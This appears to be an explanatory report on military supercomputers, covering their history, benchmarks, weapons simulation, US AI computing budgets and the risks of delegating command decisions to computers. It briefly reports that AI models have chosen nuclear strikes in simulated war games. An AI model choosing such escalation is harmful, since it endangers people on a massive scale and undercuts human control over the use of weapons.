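# Military supercomputers and the risks of delegating control to them

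## What is a military supercomputer, and what does it mean to give it control?

A supercomputer is a machine of thousands of linked processors working on one problem, among the fastest of its time. A military supercomputer is one that a state owns or pays for mainly to serve its defence, and the term has no stricter technical meaning. The hardware is often the same as in civilian machines. For example, El Capitan, at the US nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, is the same model as a smaller machine owned by the Italian energy company Eni, according to the June 2026 edition of TOP500 (2026), a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest machines.

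States have paid for many of the largest computers since the 1940s, first for codebreaking, weapons design and air defence, and now also for artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these computers became part of command and control, meaning the people, procedures and machines through which commanders learn what is happening and give orders. The worry about handing over control comes from this use. The control handed over can range from very little, as when a general reads a computer's weather forecast before an attack, to a great deal, as when missiles fire whenever a program's output crosses a threshold. Many real arrangements fall in between.

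### How a supercomputer divides a problem

A supercomputer consists of nodes, self-contained computers with their own processors and memory, connected by a fast network. Programmers split a problem into pieces, assign each piece to a different processor, and write the instructions for combining the results.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses the spread of heat as an example in its training course. The programmer lays a grid over a surface and gives each processor one patch of it. Each processor calculates the temperatures in its own patch for the next instant. But heat flows between patches, so no processor can continue until it has the latest temperatures from its neighbours. The processors repeat this cycle of computing, exchanging edge values and waiting, so the slowest one limits the speed of the whole machine. A simulation of a nuclear explosion has the same basic form, with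 far more physics in each patch. Unconnected desktop computers would be nearly useless for it, whatever their combined speed.

Extra processors only help up to a point. Suppose a fraction P of a program can run in parallel, while the remaining fraction S has to run one step after another. With N processors, the program runs faster by this factor:

speedup = 1 / (P/N + S)

Under Amdahl's law, if 95% of a program can run in parallel, ten processors make it about 6.9 times faster, a thousand make it 19.6 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than 20 times faster.

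Making the problem bigger gets around the limit. In one example from the Livermore course, a grid calculation spends 85 seconds on parallel work and 15 on serial work. Doubling the grid in both directions and halving the time step multiplies the parallel work by eight, to 680 seconds, but leaves the serial work at 15. The parallel share rises from 85% to nearly 98%. Very large machines therefore suit problems that can always use a finer grid, such as simulating explosions and weather. They help much less with a short chain of steps that must happen in order.

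### How engineers measure speed

Supercomputer speed is usually measured in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. Exascale means 10^18 of these a second. The current fastest supercomputer, LineShine in Shenzhen, China, reached 2.198 exaflops. WTOP's *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest for first time* (2026) describes this as more than 2 quintillion calculations a second.

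That figure comes from one test, HPL, in which the machine solves a huge set of linear equations. Other tests give very different numbers. Most of the figures below come from TOP500, but the mixed-precision figure for El Capitan comes from ScienceBlog's *El Capitan supercomputer dominates three global rankings*.

| Measure (exaflops) | What it captures | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
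| Theoretical peak | Every processor busy all the time | 2.74 | 2.82 |
| HPL | Sustained speed on linear equations | 2.20 | 1.81 |
| HPCG | Memory-heavy work, closer to real science | 0.022 | 0.017 |
| HPL-MxP | Linear equations with lower-precision arithmetic allowed | 7.92 | 16.7 |

On HPCG, both machines reach only about 1% of their headline speed because their processors spend most of their time waiting for data. LineShine leads the official ranking, but El Capitan is about twice as fast on the mixed-precision test, which allows lower-precision arithmetic. A claim that a country has the world's fastest computer therefore means little without knowing which kind of arithmetic it refers to.

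### Simulation machines and AI clusters

Precision is also the main technical difference between a machine for simulation and one for AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) compares high and low precision to writing a sum of money as $15,228,349,053.84 or as "$15 billion". The long form takes more memory and computation. Simulations generally need it, with 64 bits per number as standard, because small rounding errors can add up over millions of time steps. Training an AI model gradually adjusts billions of numbers using data and still works well with rounding, so developers have moved to 16-bit and now partly to 8-bit numbers.

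An AI cluster is a supercomputer built to train or run AI models. It is made mainly of graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do low-precision arithmetic very quickly. Supercomputers with similar scores on the HPL benchmark can differ greatly in how fast they do this arithmetic. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Eagle, which has GPUs, and Japan's Fugaku, which has none. The two score 0.56 and 0.44 exaflops on HPL, but in 8-bit arithmetic Eagle's theoretical maximum is 29 exaflops and Fugaku's is 4.3.

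TOP500 is a poor guide to who has the most computing power for AI, because owners submit their machines voluntarily and many companies don't. Pilz and colleagues estimate that in March 2025 El Capitan had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus, the largest known company machine. They also found that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, though their data covered only 10–20% of the world's total.

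Only 27 new systems joined the official list in November 2026, the fewest since it began in 1993, while new hardware went to AI data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). Colossus had about 200,000 AI chips in early 2025. The two largest known AI sites now together have the equivalent of 2.1 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026).

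### Four things such a machine can do

A large computer can help to design weapons. It can analyse intelligence, recommend an action, or trigger one.

Design is the oldest of these uses that still drives purchases. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) looks after US nuclear warheads. Its head, Brandon Williams, told a conference that the agency had been the world's main customer for high-performance computing for 30 years because it models thermonuclear detonations, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*.

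The newest example is Aires Tide, an unarmed vehicle for measuring the conditions that a warhead meets on its way to a target. *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026), an essay for the defence site War on the Rocks, describes the design process. Engineers entered their requirements into a computer running a commercial AI model, which produced thousands of candidate designs. Simulations on El Capitan narrowed these down. The engineers and the model then refined the remaining designs in rounds, and people made the final choice and checked it against the original requirements. Williams estimates the saving at perhaps tenfold per flight test. He has an obvious interest in the project's success, but in the process he describes, a bad design would have to get past engineers, a factory and a test flight before it could do harm.

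Analysis turns satellite images, radar returns and intercepted messages into an account of what is happening. Recommendation ranks what a commander might do about it. Both are forms of decision support, in which a computer provides information or recommendations and a person decides. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, a September 2026 article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear risks, lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support among the uses of AI now entering nuclear organisations. It notes that many of these uses have appeared in the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran.

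Triggering is different in kind, since the computer's output itself sets off the action.

### One missile alarm, three ways

Suppose an infrared satellite picks up a hot plume over a rival's missile field. (The case is invented and much simplified. Real procedures differ between countries and are partly secret.)

If the computer's job is analysis, software compares the plume with records of past launches, checks it against other sensors and reports a probable launch of two missiles, with high confidence, on a duty officer's screen. The officer decides whether to pass the report up the chain. This is a real decision as long as she can look at the raw signal and has time to wait for radar. Software that combines many sensors may also spare her false alarms that a single sensor would have raised, which is the best argument for having it. But the same software has probably labelled other flashes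 that night as fires or sunlight on clouds, and no person reviews the signals it discards.

A second program then recommends a response. It takes "probable launch" as its starting point, estimates when the missiles will land, and ranks the options: wait for radar, get the bombers off the ground, fire interceptors, or retaliate. A commander still decides, but she picks from a list she did not draw up, based on a label she did not check. If she has only a few minutes, her choice may be reduced to accepting or rejecting the top option.

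With triggering, the label goes straight to the interceptors, which fire once the confidence score passes a set level. A person did choose that level, but she chose it months earlier, when she could not have known what this particular alarm would look like.

Designers can put a human back in the loop, which means that no action, such as firing a weapon, can happen until a person approves it. But this doesn't restore the time to decide or access to the raw signal, and without those the person has little to go on except the computer's own output.

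### Formal and gradual delegation

Delegating control means letting a computer's output take effect without a person separately deciding to act on it, or when that decision is only a formality. This can happen in two ways.

The formal way to give a machine control is for someone with authority to set a rule that it may act under certain conditions. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, has a mode in which it detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles without further orders, because a sailor could not react fast enough. The Soviet Union went much further with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, a system for passing on launch orders if a nuclear strike had destroyed the leadership. Published accounts differ on how much a surviving crew still had to do. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on the US National Security Council,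 cites Perimeter as evidence that the debate about machines and nuclear weapons is much older than current AI.

People can gradually delegate control to a system without any rule telling them to. Operators who see it give the right answer hundreds of times stop checking it. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and overlook evidence against it. Time pressure can have the same effect even on people who are alert. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that it is unclear what counts as meaningful human control if leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has sped up events so much that they need AI to keep up.

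Formal delegation is easier to govern because it leaves a document that a parliament or court can find, debate and overturn. Gradual delegation is harder to detect because the written rules don't change. Counting how often people overrule the computer could help, but a low count might mean either that the operators have stopped thinking or that the computer is usually right.

### Size and authority

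A computer's authority depends little on its size. The largest machines mostly run simulations and analyse data, and their results go to scientists who may spend weeks on them. A rule for firing an interceptor is a short series of steps that must run in order, and programs like that gain the least from thousands of processors. The electronics of 1980 were enough for Phalanx. A computer cabinet in a ship's hull can therefore have the authority to open fire even if the country's fastest computer has no authority at all.

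AI is bringing the two closer together, partly through the hardware. In July 2026, NNSA (2026) announced Mission and Vision, two supercomputers for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, which it expects to be fully in place in 2027 and 2028. Their processors are meant to run both traditional simulations and AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. The Pentagon is seeking money for its own computing power under the name AI Arsenal.

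The software matters more than the hardware. A program that simulates a warhead can do nothing else, but a general-purpose AI model can propose a design and, on the same day, summarise intercepted messages or rank targets. Moving such a model from one role to another takes new data and new permissions, but no new hardware. Physical barriers limit what a model can control, though people could choose to remove them. The computers that ran the model for Aires Tide, for example, have no connection to outside networks, so nothing on them can send an order to a missile.

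Williams acknowledges in his essay that AI models have chosen nuclear strikes in simulated war games. He distinguishes designing and building warheads, where he thinks AI can do good, from decisions to use them, which he calls "reserved for the President alone". He says AI may support the people who decide but may never replace them. US policy, as Williams describes it as head of the weapons agency, therefore gives no computer the authority to use a nuclear weapon, even one it helped design. His distinction leaves open how far computers may shape the warning the President receives, the assessment of the enemy's intentions and the list of options.

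## Why do states pay for very large computers for defence?

Governments usually defend these purchases in one of three ways. A computer can stand in for an experiment that is impossible or forbidden, some data is too secret for a machine that outsiders use, and a rival may be building something similar. (The US Air Force had another reason for SAGE, its air-defence network of the 1950s, which was that people with telephones and paper could not keep track of fast bombers.)

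Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of the forbidden experiment. They are also where the story begins.

### From ENIAC to the hydrogen bomb

The US Army paid for ENIAC, a 30-ton machine that was the first modern programmable computer. The Army's Ballistics Research Laboratory had problems of its own for ENIAC to solve, but the machine began work on 10 December 1945 with a problem from Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the atomic bomb. The program, which is still classified, probably dealt with the ignition of a hydrogen bomb, according to *December 1945*, a short history from the American Physical Society.

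Los Alamos got the first turn on ENIAC partly because of the mathematician John von Neumann, who advised both projects. He argued that the bomb calculation was the better test of a new machine because it would use about 95% of ENIAC's control units, while the Army's ballistics problems would use only about 25%. Nicholas Metropolis, one of the physicists who prepared the calculation, recalled this argument in an interview for the oral history archive Voices of the Manhattan Project.

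The physicists had a more basic need for a computer. In Edward Teller's design, the "Super", an atomic bomb had to heat hydrogen fuel until the fuel kept burning by itself. The fuel would gain energy from fusion, lose energy as radiation, and expand and cool, all at once, with each process affecting the others. No formula could predict whether the fuel would keep burning, and nobody could test it on a small scale because the test needed an atomic bomb to start it. During the war, Los Alamos staff had used punched-card machines for simpler problems, and one such procedure took three months.

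In 1951, Metropolis and his colleagues built Los Alamos its own computer, MANIAC. It weighed half a ton and could store its programs, which the original ENIAC could not. Like ENIAC, it was first used for hydrogen bomb calculations, according to the Nuclear Museum.

The case for state funding is very strong for hydrogen bomb calculations. No company needed to know whether Teller's idea could work, and the only other way to find out was to build the bomb and test it. Even so, Los Alamos did not have enough computing power to answer the question until almost ten years after 1942.

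### Simulation in place of nuclear tests

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, but it still had a large arsenal of warheads that would age and could no longer be checked by detonating them. In 1995, President Bill Clinton announced that the country would maintain the arsenal without such tests (Russell, 2015, *'ASCI' Turns 20; David Turek Offers IBM Retrospective*). This approach, called stockpile stewardship, uses simulation and laboratory experiments to keep nuclear warheads reliable.

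The computing part began in 1995 as the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) and continues as the Advanced Simulation and Computing programme (ASC). *High-Performance Computing for National Security*, a Los Alamos brochure, describes the programme's aim as developing software and hardware "far more rapidly than the commercial market would" on its own. In a 1999 review, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, put the initiative's expected cost at about $5.2 billion for the fiscal years 1996 to 2004.

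The programme wanted a machine capable of 100 teraflops (100 trillion operations a second) by 2004. In 1998 it had 1.8 teraflops, according to *Computer Simulations in Support of National Security* (1998), an article in the Livermore laboratory's magazine, Science & Technology Review. Industry did not plan to build a 100-teraflop machine until ten years after the programme wanted one, according to Route Fifty's *Nuke systems get $2.5b in race against time* (1998).

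The work was urgent because both the warheads and the people who had designed and tested them were ageing. Gil Weigand of the Energy Department told Route Fifty that the scientists then retiring were the only ones who understood the weapons well enough to validate the simulations. Once they had left, the laboratories could still run the programs, but nobody with experience of real explosions could tell when a result was wrong.

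The programme also aimed to simulate warheads in three dimensions. A two-dimensional simulation covers a slice through the warhead and assumes that the warhead is the same all the way round its axis. That is a fair assumption for a new, well-made warhead, but it fails if a crack or a patch of corrosion appears on one side, as can happen with age.

### What a finer grid costs

Simulating in three dimensions is expensive, and making the picture sharper costs far more than one might guess.

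Halving the width of the cells in a simulated cube of material multiplies the number of cells by eight, because twice as many fit along the length, the breadth and the height. The usual methods also need time steps half as long, because the program passes information only between neighbouring cells. If a shock wave travels further than about one cell in a single step, the errors grow until the results are nonsense. With eight times as many cells and twice as many steps, the simulation takes 16 times as much work.

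In general, if h is the width of a cell:

work ∝ (1/h)³ × (1/h) = 1/h⁴

The table below shows the effect of using a finer grid on the same machine, starting from a hypothetical simulation that takes one week.

| Cell width | Cells | Time steps | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | 10,000 | 1 week |
| 1/2 | 8 billion | 20,000 | 16 weeks |
| 1/4 | 64 billion | 40,000 | about 5 years |
| 1/10 | 1 trillion | 100,000 | about 190 years |

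Weigand's programme wanted each simulation to take no more than one or two weeks. A laboratory that halves the width of its simulation's cells needs a computer 16 times as fast, with eight times the memory, to stay within that limit.

By the same formula, a large increase in speed gives a much smaller gain in resolution. Going from 1.8 to 100 teraflops, a factor of about 56, allows cells only 2.7 times narrower. El Capitan is about a million times as fast as the programme's 1998 figure. If all of that speed were used to refine the grid, a cell one centimetre wide would shrink to about a third of a millimetre.

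In practice, laboratories use only part of a faster machine's extra computing power to refine the grid. They also put more physics into each cell and repeat a simulation many times with slightly different inputs, to see how much the answer changes. Programs can also save work by using small cells only where something is happening, such as along a shock front. But because the work of refining a whole grid grows with the fourth power of its resolution, weapons scientists can always make use of a faster machine, so their ability to use one is poor evidence that they need it.

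### How much machine did stewardship need?

The early criticism came from auditors at GAO, whose 1999 review, *Nuclear Weapons*, found that weak management hampered oversight of the initiative. The strategic plan was out of date and cost estimates had risen substantially. GAO found it difficult to establish which of the initiative's hundreds of milestones managers had met, which were late, and which still mattered. GAO had already criticised the department's management of its wider computer purchases in *Department of Energy Does Not Effectively Manage Its Supercomputers* (1998).

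Bad management does not show that the machines were unnecessary. GAO's more relevant finding was that significant technical challenges remained before a simulation could determine, without a nuclear test, whether a weapon would work as expected. Faster computers solve only some of these challenges. A simulation can be wrong because its cells are too coarse, and a faster machine can use finer ones. It can also be wrong because its equations misdescribe how a metal behaves at the pressures inside an exploding warhead. A finer grid does not correct these errors, and finding them takes laboratory experiments and the records of old tests.

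The argument about retiring experts supported having a fast machine by about 2004, while they would still be there to check it. It can't justify El Capitan, which is about 18,000 times as fast as the 2004 target and topped the world ranking in November 2024. The laboratories can instead argue that warheads keep moving further from the condition in which they were tested, as parts age and engineers replace them with parts made in new ways. That argument is reasonable, but it puts no obvious limit on how fast the computers should be.

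A supercomputer's ranking is also a poor guide to how well it does this kind of work. On the official test, El Capitan is about four times as fast as Japan's much older Fugaku. On the memory-heavy HPCG test, it is less than 10% faster, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2025). This suggests that a laboratory could sometimes gain more from better memory than from a higher rank, though it doesn't prove that El Capitan was a poor purchase, because weapons programs differ from HPCG.

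Engineers distinguish between a computer's capability, the largest single problem it can handle, and its capacity, the total amount of work it can do. Only capability requires one enormous machine, because several smaller ones could split a thousand medium-sized runs with slightly different inputs. The case for the largest machine therefore depends on how much of the work needs all of it, which outsiders cannot easily check because most of the work is secret.

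The fullest accounts of the programme's achievements come from the institutions that ran it. Livermore commissioned the history by Larzelere (2009), and the U.S. Department of Energy (2023) published its own 25-year record of accomplishments. Both are useful records of what the laboratories bought and did, but neither is an independent test of whether a machine half the size would have been enough. On the public evidence, the move to three-dimensional simulation justified the first big jump in speed, but it is harder to judge whether each later jump was justified.

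The next jump is planned for Los Alamos, where Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) will build two machines, Mission and Vision, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the Energy Department first announced them in October 2025. Galen Shipman, who leads the design of such systems at Los Alamos, said in NNSA's announcement that the laboratory had focused on needs such as high memory bandwidth, the rate at which processors can fetch data. This focus at least addresses the weakness that HPCG exposes. Williams, the head of NNSA, said the machines would cut the time needed for discovery "from months to minutes", but nobody can check this until they are running.

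### Data that cannot go on a shared machine

A university supercomputer typically serves hundreds of research groups. Their jobs share a network and storage, and the staff who maintain the machine can access most of what is on it. This is a sensible way to share an expensive machine for weather or chemistry research.

Weapons laboratories run warhead simulations on computers with no connection to outside networks, and admit only people with clearance, to protect the secrets in them. The input file has to contain the weapon's shape and materials, the program contains much of what its developers know about how weapons work, and the output shows how well the weapon would perform. Encryption protects files in storage or crossing a network, but an ordinary processor has to work on the decrypted numbers.

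The same reasoning now applies to AI. The commercial model that helped design the Aires Tide test vehicle ran on classified computers of this kind, with safeguards configured for national security work. According to Williams, only the US government can see the model's output there. A model trained on classified records would need at least as much protection as the records themselves, because its answers might reproduce parts of them.

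Secrecy is a good reason to have a separate machine but a weaker reason to have a very large one, and it no longer requires the state to own the hardware. FedScoop reported that in mid-2026 NNSA worked with Amazon Web Services to authorise its first cloud environment for secret and restricted data. ("Restricted data" is the legal term for information about the design and making of nuclear weapons.) If a company's data centre can hold such material safely, the state needs to control who uses the machine and how it connects to others, but does not need to own it.

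Secrecy also makes errors in weapons simulations harder to find. Outside scientists find errors in published simulations by repeating them, but they can't repeat secret ones. The laboratories have to rely on reviewers with clearance, who mostly work for the same few institutions.

### Japan and the Strategic Computing Initiative

Rivalry is the easiest argument to sell to a parliament, and the US has used it for AI before.

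In the early 1980s, Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build computers that could reason. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes how the initiative came about. DARPA commissioned this history, but withdrew its funding before Roland and Shiman had finished and never gave them full access to its files. Their account is even-handed and is the best guide to the programme.

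Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, conceived the programme as a pyramid. Better chip manufacturing would lead to better chips, which would lead to new kinds of computer, and those computers would run AI software that could see, hear, speak and think. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, sold the plan by tying it to President Reagan's military build-up and to worries in Congress about Japanese competition.

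The plan also needed military customers, so it included an application for each service. *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists a self-driving vehicle for the Army, a cockpit assistant called the "pilot's associate" for the Air Force, and battle management software for the Navy. Some computer scientists publicly objected to automated battle management. According to the Good Science Project, Clinton Kelly of DARPA helped choose applications that seemed feasible with the planned technology and would intrigue the services.

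DARPA spent about $1 billion on the programme between 1983 and 1993, on top of its ordinary computing research. Funding was less reliable than the programme's managers had planned. Those developing new computer designs hoped for $40 million in 1986 and received $24 million. They had hoped for $33 million in 1987 and $39 million in 1988, but by 1987 those figures had fallen to $20 million and $25 million. The programme as a whole received $132 million in 1988, more than expected, but its funding fell below $100 million by 1990.

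Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought the agency had sold the programme to Congress in a "hysteria" over Japan. He believed AI was possible in principle but nowhere near ready, and compared pursuing it to rowing to the moon, which would require a different kind of vehicle no matter how many rowers were added. He cut the budget for AI and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989 and ended the self-driving vehicle project.

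Robert Simpson, one of the managers of DARPA's AI work, disagreed. He compiled a list of more than 80 AI systems that were in use or in prototype, and complained that the price of one bomber would pay for a decade of research. He won back much of the basic AI budget for 1991, but the programme never produced the promised machine intelligence.

The programme failed at its stated aim, but it had considerable success with one of the means to that aim, computers that join many processors together. Several of the designs it paid for survived in the market, at least for a time, and DARPA continued the work under the name "high performance computing". ASCI later relied on the same approach, linking thousands of processors.

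Japan ended the Fifth Generation project in the 1990s without having built the reasoning computers it had planned. Michael Dertouzos, who ran the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, believed that the Japanese had modelled the project on his own university's research, and he feared that they would be better at turning that research into products. Nobody in 1983 could be sure that he was wrong, and a billion dollars over ten years was not an absurd amount to spend in case he was right. But fear of Japan also led the programme to promise thinking machines within a decade, which left Schwartz's colleagues defending goals that the science could not yet support.

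### China and a new Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar argument about China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). All 12 commissioners approved the report.

The recommendation asks Congress for two things. The first is money, with the authority to sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The second is a "DX rating" from the Secretary of Defense for items that AI development depends on. This is the highest priority rating in US defence purchasing, so suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before others. Neither request deals with testing or controlling the resulting system. The Commission did not say how much the programme should cost, according to Digital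 Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is loose. In the 1940s the government built its own laboratories and factories to make a particular device. Under the Commission's plan, the government would mostly pay companies, and the goal is not clearly defined. The Commission describes AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain, but in the same sentence says that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system could meet the first standard and fall far short of the second, so Congress would have no agreed way to tell when AGI had been achieved.

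The report called the United States and China "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. That comparison covers many technologies and would not by itself show that China was racing towards AGI. But the proposal found a ready audience. Axios (2025), introducing an interview with two of the commissioners, described a broad appetite in both parties to outcompete China.

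China has since become stronger on one measure, the world ranking of supercomputers. Its LineShine machine took first place in June 2026, the first Chinese system to do so since 2017, according to TOP500. Its processors, network, storage and system software are all Chinese, according to Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026). The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state and has reason to promote the machine, but TOP500 also describes the processors and network as custom-made. China can evidently build a leading machine for simulation without American chips. However, LineShine draws 42 megawatts to El Capitan's 30, according to Tom's Hardware, and El Capitan does about 17% more calculations per unit of energy.

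The balance looks very different in AI computing. Global Times quotes a Chinese official who put the country's "intelligent computing" capacity at 2,592 exaflops in September 2026, up 146% in a year. That figure uses another measure of speed, so it isn't comparable with LineShine's 2.2. ITPro reported a TOP500 estimate that five big American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If that is even roughly right, the United States had a large lead in the resource that the Commission wanted it to race for, and private companies had paid for it.

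A large lead in hardware doesn't guarantee a lead in AI, and China's capacity is growing fast. The evidence that China is a serious competitor is much stronger than the evidence for the claim about Japan ever was. That alone doesn't show that the US government needs a crash programme of its own, and the Commission's comparison with the 1940s adds little support for one.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump established the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the mission and plans to link the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and instruments into one platform on which researchers can use AI. The mission covers civilian science as well as weapons, and it includes new machines outside the weapons laboratories, such as Solstice and Equinox, which Nvidia and Oracle are to build at Argonne National Laboratory.

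The Pentagon is paying part of the bill. It plans to provide more than $200 million in the 2026 fiscal year and more than $1.3 billion in 2027, according to MyChesCo's *Department of War Commits $1.5 Billion to AI Research Initiative*. Of this, $30 million and then a projected $150 million would go to DB-FORGE, a computing environment for biosecurity that the Pentagon is developing with Livermore. The Pentagon also plans to hand over decades of data on aircraft, water flow, sound and sensors. In plain dollars, ignoring inflation, two years of this would cost more than DARPA's ten-year programme. (The Pentagon's AI Arsenal request is separate.)

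Genesis changes the purpose of nuclear weapons computing, which under stockpile stewardship was to keep existing warheads reliable. Williams writes that the platform will help to improve warhead designs, discover materials and speed up production. He wants to devise new weapons, beyond those already planned, quickly enough to influence what adversaries decide. He denies that this is an arms race and calls it a "capabilities race". In his view, if the United States can field a tailored weapon quickly, rivals have less reason to develop novel ones.

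That could happen, but rivals could also respond by speeding up their own design work, much as Washington responded to the Fifth Generation project by starting its own programme. Williams's argument holds only if there is some reason, other than a faster computer, to expect Russia and China to behave differently.

NNSA's first claimed result from Genesis is the Aires Tide test vehicle. In June, NNSA (2026) announced that the vehicle had been 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop with AI, simulation and 3D printing than it would have been with traditional manufacturing. Scientists dropped it twice in May from 32,000 feet over the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and NNSA called both tests successful.

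Aires Tide did fly, but the reported savings are less certain. NNSA's announcement compares the vehicle with a traditional project but gives no costs or dates for that project. Williams's later figure of perhaps tenfold is for each flight test, so it may measure something different. The team also changed the design and manufacturing methods together, so outsiders can't tell how much of the saving came from AI and how much from printing the parts.

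The test was also fairly undemanding. A vehicle dropped from the height of an airliner moves far more slowly than a warhead returning from space, and it contains no nuclear explosive to simulate. El Capitan and Venado, the two supercomputers used for the design, both existed before Genesis began. Aires Tide is therefore decent evidence that the laboratories can use such machines to build simple hardware quickly. It provides very little evidence about whether linking all the laboratories together is worth the money or the method would work for a warhead.

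### When companies outspend the state

ASCI was founded on the argument that the market would be too slow. In the 1990s the government wanted a machine ten years before the market would have produced it, and could get one because it was then the most important customer. At an Amazon conference in mid-2026, Williams said that industry now invests far more in AI than the government does, and that the government "can no longer set the pace". Buying a computer used to take five to seven years, and he said that an agency that still worked that way could not keep up. He added that an agency that builds its own separate systems falls behind, because industry has moved on by the time they are finished.

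His argument is hard to dispute for AI, even though it suits cloud companies and his audience was a cloud company's customers. A government that spent years building its own AI cluster to match industry would probably end up with a smaller, older version of what it could have rented.

Simulation has different needs from the AI market, which favours chips that are fast at low-precision arithmetic. If chip makers follow their largest customers, the processors that suit weapons physics could become scarce or slow to improve, and state money might be the main thing keeping them available. Los Alamos is trying to influence the design of Nvidia's processors by working with the company from an early stage. Its needs overlap with those of other customers, including weather services and oil companies, but it has less influence than it had when ASCI began.

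Money may not be enough to get the hardware, either. ITPro reports that memory and other components have become hard to buy because the big AI companies dominate the market. A priority rating like the one the Commission proposed could move the government to the front of the queue, but it would make other customers wait, including the companies whose progress Williams says the government now depends on.

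The strongest case is for a limited number of secure machines for problems that have no commercial buyer, with the largest reserved for simulations that need them. The case for a state-owned rival to the commercial AI clusters is much weaker. Renting also has a drawback, which Williams touched on when he said that the government could no longer "set the terms". A weapons laboratory that relies on a company's chips, cloud and AI model must largely accept the company's decisions about what to make and when to stop making it.

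## How much computing power are armed forces gathering today?

Nobody outside government can add up the world's military computing power, because some of the machines are secret, others also serve civilian scientists, and armed forces rent a growing share of their computing power from companies. The United States publishes by far the most detail, but much of it describes funding that the Pentagon has requested but may not receive.

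In April 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for $29.5 billion to build an "AI Arsenal" in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. This is the largest request, and it goes against Williams's warning that an agency building its own separate systems will fall behind industry.

### What the AI Arsenal would contain

*Procurement, Defense-Wide* (2026), one volume of the Department of War's budget request, includes a plan to build data centres at several sites at the same time and equip them with a first set of GPUs and AI supercomputers. (The Pentagon has called itself the Department of War since 2025.) The buildings would be protected against attack and would meet the standard for a SCIF, the kind of secure facility in which the US government handles its most sensitive intelligence.

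Pentagon offices currently buy GPU clusters separately, as they need them. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) calls this "operationally inefficient and fiscally unsustainable." A cluster on one office's network can stand idle while another office waits for computing time. Ten small clusters in different places also can't easily do the work of one large one, because the processors that train a large AI model have to exchange results constantly, like those in the heat calculation, and long distances slow them down.

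The overview describes a core for training models and regional computing centres in the United States and abroad. Some of the centres would be located beside the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or in a field such as cyber warfare. Units in the field would get smaller computers in containers. A model could then be trained at the core and run close to the people using it, which would help if an enemy cut the long-distance links.

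In DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, a Pentagon official called all this "government-owned AI infrastructure" and said it would serve the whole federal government. But according to the overview, some of the money would go to computing capacity that contractors own and operate.

The budget book does not give the number of GPUs, their sites or the price per machine. The item's title, "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal Strategy Development", sounds more like the start of a plan than a construction project, and a code beside it means "not service ready". Nothing in the book suggests that the Pentagon spent money on the AI Arsenal in earlier years.

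The Pentagon has also planned little regular funding for the AI Arsenal after 2027. The AI Arsenal makes up 96% of a budget line that would grow from $2.1 billion in 2026 to $30.7 billion in 2027, but the regular funding planned for that line from 2028 to 2031 never exceeds $440 million a year. GPUs need electricity and staff from the start and replacement after a few years, so the Pentagon would have to find the money for these elsewhere.

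Pilz and colleagues put the hardware cost of xAI's Colossus, which has 200,000 chips, at about $7 billion. At that price, $29.5 billion spent entirely on hardware would buy roughly four such machines, or 840,000 chips. Based on their comparison of Colossus with El Capitan, those chips would have nearly 20 times El Capitan's performance on AI work. Chips and their prices have changed since, and secure buildings are expensive, so the real number could be very different. But even this generous estimate is well below the 2.1 million H100 equivalents at the two largest known commercial sites.

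### Why the press reported three different totals

In spring 2026, news reports put the Pentagon's request for AI computing at $4.2 billion, nearly $30 billion or $46 billion. All three figures are correct, but they cover different things.

| Budget line | Who would spend it | Request ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Arsenal (procurement) | Office of the Secretary of Defense | 29.5 |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure (procurement) | Defense Information Systems Agency | 4.2 |
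| Sovereign AI Infrastructure (operations and maintenance) | Defense Information Systems Agency | 12.3 |
| **Total** | | **46.0** |

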